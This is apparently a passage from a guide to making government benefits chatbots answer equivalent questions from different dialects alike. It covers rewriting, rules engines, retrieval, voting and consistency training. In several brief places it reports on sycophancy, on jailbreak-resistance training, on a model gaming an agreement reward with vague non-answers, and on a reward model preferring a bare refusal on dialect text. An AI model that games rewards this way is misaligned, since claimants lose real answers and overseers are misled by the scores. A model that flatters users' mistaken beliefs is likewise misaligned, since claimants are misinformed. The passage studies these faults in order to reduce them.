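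Claude Opus 5 has the top score, 76.93%, on Vals AI's leaderboard of 12 October 2026, which allows both conversation and search. Claude Fable 5.1 is about two points behind and Wonder Full about three. Claude Opus 5 worked for about 30 minutes on each question, which few claimants would tolerate. Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and scored 65.29%. An agency should therefore test its assistant at the speed it will offer.

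GOV.UK Chat takes an average of 10.7 seconds to answer a question. In a web pilot with 10,136 users, its developers noticed that it couldn't confidently answer questions phrased in certain ways, so some people got no answer. They then let it ask a clarifying question when a message was ambiguous. It now answers 88% of questions within its remit, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The post gives no earlier answer rate, so the effect of the clarifying questions is unknown.

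The assistant's accuracy rose from 76% to 90% over the same project because of the developers' work and better models. If the 90% covers only questions that got an answer, about 79% of the questions within its remit get an accurate answer. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* describes a smaller, tax-only test that suggested lower accuracy. In one reply, the first line looked like a definitive answer, and the advice to check an income threshold came later. A condition that could change the answer should be in the first sentence, since some people will stop reading there.

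The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) announced the assistant's release in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that the app then had 563,000 registered users, who could opt in to the assistant. The official app page, *Download the GOV.UK app* (Government Digital Service, 2025), still calls the assistant experimental.

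Clarifying questions can also create unequal treatment, because a model that makes up its own may ask Carol for proof of facts that it accepts from Denise. A fixed list of questions for each topic prevents this. The service skips a question only if the claimant has already answered it, and the operator compares how many questions different groups have to answer.

### Rewriting messages in a standard form

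The service can have one model rewrite every message in plain standard English before another model answers it. This targets the directional gap because it removes most of the differences in spelling, grammar and tone that set one group's messages apart.

Priest tried this with 500 of the bank complaints, each written in 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini was told to rewrite all 18,000 versions in a plain, neutral, polite and chronological style while preserving every fact. It then chose a remedy for each, on a three-step scale from no action to money. The gap in remedies between college and high-school styles shrank by 94%, and the gap between high and low social status shrank by 87%. The model still responded to changes in the relevant facts almost as strongly as it did without the rewriting.

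The improvement looks smaller when only awards of money count, with the status gap falling by about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points. Priest had the model decide 100 of the complaints again on a single day, but the results were too imprecise to confirm either reduction.

The same rewrites had a different effect on Jev, the system that gives probabilities. Its small gaps in favor of older and college-educated styles reversed direction and stayed nearly the same size. An operator therefore can't assume a rewriting step that helps one model will help another, and has to repeat the audit after adding one.

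Rewriting also didn't make decisions on individual complaints detectably more stable. According to Priest, this is probably because a standardizing rewrite is a new paraphrase, so 36 messages become 36 slightly different standard messages, and the differences still affect the model's decisions.

A rewriter can also change the facts. At least one of Priest's two auditing models flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardized texts. In a benefits case, "they put me on nights n i had nobody for my kid so i left" could become "I left because the night shift did not suit my childcare arrangements." The second version sounds like a preference, so the claimant could lose her good-cause argument.

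*A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard against such losses. One prompt has the model act as a translator, using a short description of the dialect to put the question into standard English. A second prompt has the model answer from the privacy policy. The translator then compares the answer with the original question and can send it back for revision up to twice.

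On one set of questions, the largest gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores on different dialects fell from 0.093 to 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on standard English also rose, from 0.394 to 0.601, so much of the overall improvement must have come from the extra prompting and checking rather than the translation. The translator changed 23% of the first answers. Of those changes, 63% corrected an error and 24% introduced one, so the translator introduced errors into about 5.5% of all answers.

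Klisura and colleagues used rule-based software to produce the dialect text, so real messages may be harder to translate. The best version of the method also requires knowing which dialect the user writes in. A benefits service that adopts the method should keep the original message next to the translation and let the claimant correct any factual errors in the translation.

### Extracting facts for a rules engine

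A more thorough change is to have a rules engine calculate eligibility instead of the language model. A rules engine is ordinary software that applies coded legal rules to structured facts. The model only turns the message into those facts, and the engine always gives the same result for the same facts.

Denise's coworker, who earns $14.30 an hour for 28 hours a week, receives a paycheck every two weeks. She writes: "its just me, my check is 800.80 before taxes, rent n lights 900, can i get stamps". The model fills in a form:

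| Fact | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Household size | 1 | "its just me" |
| Pay before tax | $800.80 | "my check is 800.80 before taxes" |
| How often | Missing | |
| Rent and utilities | $900 | "rent n lights 900" |
| Aged 60 or over, or disabled | Missing | |

The service adds the state and the date, then asks for the two missing facts. She replies "every other friday" and "no". (A real form would also need facts such as student and immigration status.)

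The engine converts her two-weekly pay to a monthly figure. In a state that multiplies weekly pay by 4.3, it multiplies two-weekly pay by 2.15, which gives $1,721.72, under the $1,729 limit. The engine then subtracts 20% of her wages and the standard deduction of $217, leaving $1,160.38. Her housing costs exceed half of that by $319.81, and subtracting this excess gives a net income of $840.57. Thirty percent of her net income, rounded up, is $253, so she should receive $306 − $253 = $53 a month.

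If the model had guessed "weekly" for the missing pay period, the engine would have calculated her income as $3,443.44 and found her ineligible. If it had guessed "twice a month", her income would have been $1,601.60 and her benefit $97. The arithmetic is correct in all three cases. The inconsistency now comes from extracting the facts rather than from the calculation, and a claimant who writes "every other friday" in her first message avoids it.

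If a model extracts each of six facts correctly 98% of the time, independently, it gets all six right only 89% of the time. But extraction errors are much easier to find than errors in prose, because a tester can run 1,000 variants through the extraction step and have software compare the completed forms exactly, without another language model as grader.

The model should quote the words that support each fact and leave the field blank if there are none. The service should also repeat the facts in plain words before it gives a result: "You live alone and your pay is $800.80 every two weeks before tax. Is that right?" Some people will press "yes" without reading, so the confirmation will catch only some errors.

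A rules engine can't settle questions of judgment, such as whether a couple who share only some meals count as one household. If the model decides this and enters it into the engine, the answer can still vary with the wording of the question, and the engine's exact dollar amount will make the answer look more certain than it is.

### Writing the coded rules

The service also needs the law written as code, which language models can help produce. The Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments by Georgetown University researchers with GPT-4o. When they gave it policy documents but no template and asked it to find the rules, the output depended heavily on how they phrased the request. With a template but no documents, it got every income and asset limit wrong for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. With passages from the official manuals, it got nearly all the rules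 right.

Writing working software was harder. The researchers used three prompting methods to ask GPT-4o for a program that decides whether someone in Georgia has to register for work under SNAP. Even the best program was only partly correct. One program needed the person's school status but never collected it, so it stopped with an error. In another attempt, the draft logic exempted every caregiver, although the exemption covers only those who care for a young child or an incapacitated person.

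Current models write far better code than GPT-4o, but better code doesn't settle what an ambiguous rule means. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine newer models translate ten provisions of EU law into logical conditions, then used software to search for cases in which two translations gave different results. About half of the 304 comparable pairs of translations disagreed on at least one case, and pairs with a similar structure disagreed about as often as the others.

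Some disagreements were plain mistakes. One model required two conditions for a contract term to count as not individually negotiated, when either should have been enough. Other disagreements reflected legal uncertainty. The translations split four to four on whether the AI Act bans a system marketed to police that sorts people by race.

Before launch, an agency can have several models code the same rule, collect the cases on which they disagree and ask a policy expert to decide them. The expert still needs to test cases on which the models agree, because they may all have made the same mistake, and the live code would apply it to everyone.

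### Retrieving the same passages

For the many questions that don't need a calculation, the service usually searches official documents. At its launch in September, the US government's America.gov drew on more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*).

Two wordings of the same question can retrieve different passages. To prevent this, the service can assign the message to a topic, such as "gross income limit", and then fetch the passages that a policy expert has chosen for that topic, state and date. It would fetch the current income table for both "What's the SNAP income limit?" and "I only get 28 hours, can I get stamps?" The model can still choose the wrong topic, but a tester can check that choice as easily as they can check an extracted fact.

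Fixed passages work only if the right document is in the collection. In the Georgetown experiments, GPT-4o gave a wrong rule for how long Georgia approves benefits because the relevant text was missing. The researchers concluded that a model given retrieved text tends to answer as if the text must contain the answer. The service should therefore be able to report that it found no answer.

Some of the missing documents aren't public. In a sample conversation from Public Benefits Bench, a user asks how long leftover SNAP money stays on her card in Missouri. The model finds two options that federal rules permit but can't determine which one Missouri uses, partly because the state's policy memos are behind a password. According to the experts' notes, Missouri removes the money 274 days after issuing it, even if she has used the card. Missouri's own assistant could have the relevant memo in its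 collection.

Checking replies against the retrieved text is useful, but it doesn't show whether that text is up to date. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six evaluation criteria, one of which is that responses strictly follow the retrieved content. A reply that repeats last year's income limit from an outdated page meets that criterion.

### Approved answers

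The service can go further and have the model choose an approved answer instead of writing one. The agency approves a text such as "For a household of [size], the monthly income limit before tax is [amount]", and software fills in the blanks. If the model picks the same text for Denise and Carol, their answers can't differ. A human translator also has to check the Spanish version only once, instead of reviewing a new translation every few seconds.

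Approved texts fail when the model picks the wrong one or when a question contains two issues. If Carol asks whether she can appeal and also mentions that she has moved to another state, a single stored answer will probably miss something. A reasonable compromise is to keep the material parts of the answer fixed, such as the verdict, amount, deadline and appeal route, and let the model write the explanation around them.

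Saving the model's own replies and reusing them for similar questions is riskier. An embedding model may represent a message with a wage of $1,710 and one with $1,750 almost identically, so the second claimant could get the first one's answer. Reuse also repeats an error until somebody deletes the saved reply.

### Past decisions as examples

Showing the model how the office decided similar cases can make its decisions less reliable, although it seems a natural way to meet the legal duty to decide like cases alike. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. They gave models 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims, each with the written policy and three closely similar past cases.

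Changing only the recorded outcomes of past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39 percentage points. An instruction to decide only from the written criteria and the facts of the current request reduced the effect to 29 points. A warning that the past decisions might be wrong reduced it to 22 points.

Three of the six Claude and GPT models also followed the recorded outcomes. The largest ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not, but the facts of the past cases influenced all six. When Yao and colleagues removed the outcomes, the models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve the new request when shown past cases that deserved approval than when shown past cases that deserved denial. In one example, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek treated this as a minor inconvenience compared with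 past cases in which rentals had no water at all.

Past cases picked by a search tool lowered the models' agreement with human annotators even when the recorded outcomes were correct. Compared with using no past cases, agreement fell by about 20 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 15 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Yao and colleagues chose requests that DeepSeek found difficult and wrote the past cases themselves, so the effects in a real benefits office may be smaller. Equal treatment is still clearly at risk, because the model may judge the same hardship differently if Carol's wording brings up severe hardship cases and Denise's brings up mild ones. An agency that wants the assistant to follow its past practice should have experts write that practice down as guidance, and should give the model the same guidance every time.

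### Temperature zero and voting

The last source of disagreement is the randomness in how the model chooses words. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this randomness, but two wordings of the same question can still get different answers.

Setting the temperature to 0 can make answers to equivalent questions agree more often or less often. Suppose the chance of "you qualify" is 90% for Denise's wording and 80% for Carol's. With random sampling at temperature 1, they get different answers 26% of the time. At temperature 0, both always get the likelier answer, "you qualify". But if the chances are 55% and 45%, sampling gives them different answers about half the time, while at temperature 0 Denise is always told that she qualifies and Carol that she doesn't. The disagreements between styles that Priest found in GPT-4o-mini also occurred at temperature 0.

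Voting has a similar effect. The service runs the same message several times and uses the most common verdict. If the model is right 70% of the time, a majority vote over five runs is right 84% of the time, and the repeat noise falls from 42% to 27%. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers that to 32%, because it favors the more common answer whether or not it is correct. The service has to vote on the verdict, amount and deadline separately, since no two full replies will be identical.

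Priest found little benefit from taking a vote over several rewordings. With a majority vote over three standard styles, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate on money went from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change that could be due to chance. To remove the remaining difference, the operator has to change the model's input or train it to answer both wordings alike.

A split vote is still a useful warning. If five runs divide three to two, the service can ask another question or pass the case to staff. Priest simulated referring the 20% most uncertain complaints and detected no difference in referral rates between writing styles. An agency should check this for its own claimants, because sending mostly dialect writers to a slow phone line would treat them unequally in a new way.

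### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier chats or a profile change the answer | Pass on only the facts the question needs | A relevant fact, such as age, goes missing |
| One claimant leaves out a fact | Ask from a fixed list of questions | People give up before the end |
| One dialect or style gets worse answers | Rewrite the message and check the reply against the original | The rewrite changes a fact or reverses the gap |
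| The model miscalculates or compares the wrong figures | Use a rules engine | The extracted facts or the coded rules are wrong |
| Different wordings bring up different passages | Fetch fixed passages by topic, state and date | The right document is missing or out of date |
| A deadline or appeal route appears in only some replies | Insert approved text | The model picks the wrong text |
| Similar past cases sway the decision | Replace them with written guidance | The guidance doesn't cover the case |
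| Identical messages get different answers | Lower the temperature or take a vote | A common error becomes more frequent |
| The rule calls for judgment | Have staff decide, with written guidance | Staff disagree with one another |

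## Training models to answer equivalent questions alike

The design changes described so far leave the model unchanged. Training changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it produces, so it can correct a fault inside the model, such as a tendency to misread "stay". Training also causes some of these faults.

### How training creates the gap

Most of the English text that language models learn from is standard English. Adding text in other dialects can help, but not dependably. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three open models further on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English, then fine-tuned them on a smaller set of example replies. On a language test rewritten in African American English, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 56.1 to 65.6, but Gemma 3 4B's fell from 52.8 to 43.7.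 Qwen3's score on a general reasoning test also fell, from 70.0 to 53.7, and recovered only after another stage of training.

Developers also train models on people's preferences between replies. Because people can't rate millions of replies, developers build a reward model, a program that scores each reply as a person might, and adjust the language model so that its replies score higher.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. Software converted the prompts and replies into the dialect the researchers call African American Language. All 17 models then picked the better reply less often, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked where to euthanize a sick dog. A reward model preferred the sympathetic reply when both replies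 were in standard English, but preferred a bare refusal when both were in the dialect.

The reward models also scored the converted replies lower than the originals. But on texts written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no clear difference. Awkward machine conversion may therefore explain part of the penalty, though the human-written texts were mostly tweets, which reward models don't usually score.

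A benefits assistant normally answers Carol in standard English, but the study gives no accuracy figure for standard English replies to a dialect question. Although it shows that reward models are less reliable on dialect text, it doesn't show how much worse Carol's answers become. An operator that trains with a reward model can check this by having the model score the same two replies after Denise's message and after Carol's.

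### One correct answer for many wordings

The simplest fix is paraphrase augmentation. The trainer collects many variants of a base scenario and fine-tunes the model to give the expert's answer to each. If formal and slang messages about $1,710 are all paired with "You're under the limit", the slang no longer predicts a different answer.

The variants must keep the facts of the original question, which is hard to guarantee when a model writes them. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), a model turned "What nationality was Person X?" into "What was the ethnic background of Person X?" A system that answered 37.0% of the original questions correctly got only 27.4% of the model's paraphrases right. When the paraphrasing model could see the correct answer, the system got 36.4% right. Training on paraphrases that changed the question would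 have taught the system wrong answers.

Fine-tuning may also teach only the wordings in the training set. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) used puzzles about the order of people in a line, where "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is behind Amy" are equivalent. After training, Qwen3.5 9B reached 100% on the kinds of relation it had trained on. On "in front of" and "behind", which were not in the training set, it gave matching answers to 56.6–58.3% of equivalent pairs, compared with 57.3% before training.

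Dialect results are somewhat better. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, trained Llama 2 7B further on German, Italian and Arabic web text, and in some runs they changed single letters at random. They deliberately added no dialect text, yet the model usually did better on dialects of all three languages. Across nine tasks, the average gain was about 4.3 points with the altered spelling and 2.8 points with ordinary text, so most of the improvement came from further training in the language. Random misspellings are easy to produce, but they can't teach a model the meaning of dialect phrases such as "I been told them".

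### Adding a penalty for disagreement

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct answer. A consistency loss adds a penalty when two variants lead to different probabilities. For variants $x_1$ and $x_2$ with the correct answer $y$, one version is

$$L = -\ln P_1(y) - \ln P_2(y) + \lambda \sum_k P_1(k)\ln\frac{P_1(k)}{P_2(k)}$$

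where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the model's probabilities for each possible answer $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

Suppose the model gives "you qualify" a probability of 90% for Denise's wording and 60% for Carol's. The divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.226$$

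The penalty falls to 0.037 if training raises Carol's probability to 80%, and to zero at 90%. It is also zero if both women have a 10% chance of hearing that they qualify, so the loss must include the terms for the correct answer. Even then, the penalty doesn't remove repeat noise, because it is zero whenever the two women's probabilities match.

Jiang and Zhai added a similar penalty to their fine-tuning, but agreement on the unfamiliar puzzles was 58.3% with it and 58.0% without it. The penalty probably made little difference because the model already answered the training puzzles perfectly, which left almost no disagreement to penalize.

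Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to dialect more directly in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They had Llama 3.1 8B rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness, then trained it to give tweets in African American English the same ratings it had given matching tweets in standard English. The average gap between the dialects shrank for about half the traits and grew for the others. When the model rated both tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. An agency that trains a model on single messages therefore can't assume the result will hold when staff use it to rank applications against each other.

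### Using the model's own answer as the target

Consistency training doesn't need an expert's answer because it trains the model on its own reply. The trainer asks a plain question and saves the model's reply, then adds irrelevant text to the question and fine-tunes the model to give the saved reply to the altered version. For Denise, the plain question could be "Can someone who lives alone on $1,710 a month get SNAP?" and the altered one could begin "I'm pretty sure I earn too much, but".

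*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Google models. The models agreed less often with a user's wrong suggestion and stayed about as accurate on general knowledge. A second version, which matches the model's internal activity instead of its words, reduced sycophancy about as much. Training a model on replies saved from an older, weaker model usually worked less well than training it on its own replies.

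The method also preserves the model's errors. If the model uses last year's income limit to answer the plain question, it learns to give the same wrong answer to both versions. The method can also make models that already agree with users too much agree even more, according to research by Africa and Mani cited in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026).

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four forms of consistency training on two small models. The training questions were multiple-choice and opened with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four forms reduced the influence of wrong hints, but usually much less when the hint came after the answer options. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, two of the forms removed less than a tenth of its effect. This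 matters for questions such as "I make too much for stamps at $1,710, right?", where the pressure to agree comes partly from the last word. A trainer should vary where the claimant's mistaken belief appears across the training messages, placing it at the beginning, middle or end.

### Rewarding agreement within a group

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several replies to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. Training can encourage consistency if the program scores each reply by how well it matches the replies to equivalent versions of the question.

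The 2025 paper on group similarity rewards does this with a method called Con-RAG, for systems that retrieve documents before answering. With $n$ wordings and $g$ replies to each, reply $j$ to wording $i$ earns

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u \neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the reply and sim measures its similarity to another reply. Suppose there are three wordings with two replies each. The first and third wordings each get one "you qualify" and one "you don't", and the second gets "you qualify" twice. If sim is 1 for matching verdicts and 0 otherwise, "you qualify" earns 3/4 under the first wording, because three of the four replies to the other wordings agree with it. "You don't" earns 1/4. Training therefore moves the first wording toward "you qualify". If most replies had been wrong, it would have moved toward the wrong answer just as readily.

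Con-RAG measures similarity mainly by shared words. That is too crude for benefits, since a reply with the wrong deadline can differ from the right one by a single word. A benefits version should extract the verdict, amount and deadline from each reply and compare those.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and, on short questions, an additional reward for correctness. Another model judged how often answers to different wordings agreed. The results for two sets of short questions also show how much of the disagreement came from retrieval:

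| Questions | Model | Agreement when each wording retrieves its own documents | Agreement when all wordings get the same documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Before training | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| TriviaQA | After training | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| MuSiQue | Before training | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| MuSiQue | After training | 72.3% | 92.7% |

Supplying the same documents gave most of the benefit of training without changing the model, so an agency should fix its retrieval first. On the harder MuSiQue questions, though, combining training with the same documents worked far better than either alone.

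GRPO also seems to generalize to new material better than ordinary fine-tuning. Jiang and Zhai rewarded correct answers and added a bonus for agreement across versions of a puzzle. On 12 relations that the model hadn't trained on, agreement rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. This was the better of two runs, and the methods used different data and amounts of training, so the result doesn't prove that GRPO is generally better. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studied models that judge cases against several rules. Fine-tuning on consistent examples generalized poorly in early experiments, so the researchers turned to GRPO with a consistency reward.

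### Equal entropy, different advice

A reward is only as good as the thing it measures. Prabhune and colleagues used GRPO on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in the user's gender. Their reward combined two scores, both based on the Shannon entropy of a reply:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Here $p(v)$ is the share of the text made up of symbol $v$. The helpfulness score rises with entropy, and the stability score rises as the entropies of the male and female replies get closer.

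| Subject | Model | Mean entropy, male | Mean entropy, female | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Before training | 4.56 | 4.62 | 0.07 |
| Jobs | After training | 4.56 | 4.56 | 0.84 |
| Investments | Before training | 4.35 | 4.56 | 0.16 |
| Investments | After training | 4.45 | 4.48 | 0.72 |

The averages moved closer together, but neither gap was statistically significant before training. The gap widened on some individual questions. For a question about giving up a government pension for a raise, it was negligible before training ($p$ = 0.91) and clear afterwards ($p$ = 0.007), although a result like that can occur by chance with about 50 questions.

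Two replies can also have the same entropy but give different advice. "You have 90 days to appeal" and "You have 30 days to appeal" have equal entropy because the only change is to replace one digit that appears once with another. A model that gave Denise the first reply and Carol the second would get a perfect stability score. The study shows that GRPO can make a chosen statistic more equal, but it gives no evidence that men and women got the same advice.

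### Checking a trained model

A model can earn an agreement reward by giving everyone a vague reply, such as "Eligibility depends on your circumstances, so contact your local office." To discourage this, Con-RAG adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model when no correct answers are available. Warning signs include shorter replies and replies that share more words while their judged agreement or accuracy falls. When the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on a set of longer questions, word overlap rose from 14.2 to 37.1, but judged agreement fell from 53.2% to 36.2% and accuracy from 61% to 22%. For a benefits assistant, the direct check is to compare the answer rate and the number of required items in each reply before and after training.

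Training only on equivalent pairs can also make a model ignore facts that matter, because no example rewards it for noticing a change. Gupta and colleagues provide indirect evidence: in their experiment, hints that named the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints that named a wrong one. The models clearly hadn't learned to tell good information from bad. Ignoring both kinds of hint may be right for a benefits question, since an unsupported hint isn't a legal fact, but an assistant needs to check when a claimant correctly points out that the limit went up in October. The trainer should mix positive controls, such as a wage of $1,750, into the training data and keep others for testing. If the trained model gets fewer of the test controls right than the original did, the training has made it worse at noticing facts that matter.

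High agreement can also hide shared errors. After Con-RAG training, answers to different wordings of the MuSiQue questions agreed 72.3% of the time, but only 23% of answers to the original questions exactly matched the correct one. Jiang and Zhai recommend sorting pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right. Before training, their 9B model gave consistent answers on 57.3% of the "in front of" puzzles, including 24.1% where both answers were wrong.

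The reward can also discourage shared errors. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then adds $\lambda$ if the answers to two orderings of a question agree and subtracts $\lambda$ if they don't. Ignoring small adjustments for length and format, a correct answer that disagrees with the other earns more ($1 - \lambda$) than a wrong answer that agrees ($-1 + \lambda$), as long as $\lambda$ is below 1.

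Finally, the improvement may not reach people whose way of writing was missing from the training data. Some of it can carry over. Training a Con-RAG model on one set of long questions raised agreement on another set from 62.8% to 69.5%, while a model trained on the second set itself reached 72.7%. But this tested a change of subject rather than dialect. A tester should keep at least one entire dialect out of training, along with some writers and some benefit rules. Holding back random messages isn't enough, because the model will have seen other messages by the same people about the same rules.

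### Contracts and open models

An agency that rents a closed model usually can't change its weights. Some suppliers sell fine-tuning, but they decide which methods to offer. The model's owner can use any of these techniques, as Google's researchers did with Gemini, so the agency's contract has to require consistent answers to equivalent questions.

The contract should specify results, not a training method, since every method described here can fail. It can require the assistant to meet the agency's pass mark and a minimum score on positive controls in every dialect and language, using test questions the supplier hasn't seen. It should also let the agency return to an earlier version if an update fails. A small agency has little influence over a company that sells one general model to millions of customers, but it has more over the contractor that builds the assistant around the model, and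 that contractor can switch to another model.

With an open model, the agency or its contractor controls the weights. Training takes a manageable amount of computing. Con-RAG used eight Nvidia A100 processors to train models with up to 8 billion parameters. Collecting expert answers and messages from real dialect speakers is likely to be harder. Open models also allow steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes and needs no training. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, steering reduced six open models' preference for continuing dialect text in standard English about twice as much as the best of the alternatives, which included fine-tuning. The study measured only this preference, so it doesn't show that steering makes answers to benefits questions more accurate.

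An agency that does train a model should keep figures that change yearly out of the weights. It can supply an income table with every training question and vary the limits in the table, so that the model learns to read the table instead of memorizing a figure such as $1,729. Otherwise, the agency may have to retrain the model every October.

Training a small model may still be worse than using a better one. On Jiang and Zhai's "in front of" puzzles, GRPO raised the 9B model's agreement to 73.3%, but a model three times its size reached 72.1% without that training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 79.2% when it answered immediately and 96.0% after a small amount of reasoning. Reasoning makes replies slower and more expensive, and results on ordering puzzles may not carry over to benefits law. But an agency can run its audit on a stronger model in a few days, and should do so before paying anyone to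 train a weaker one.
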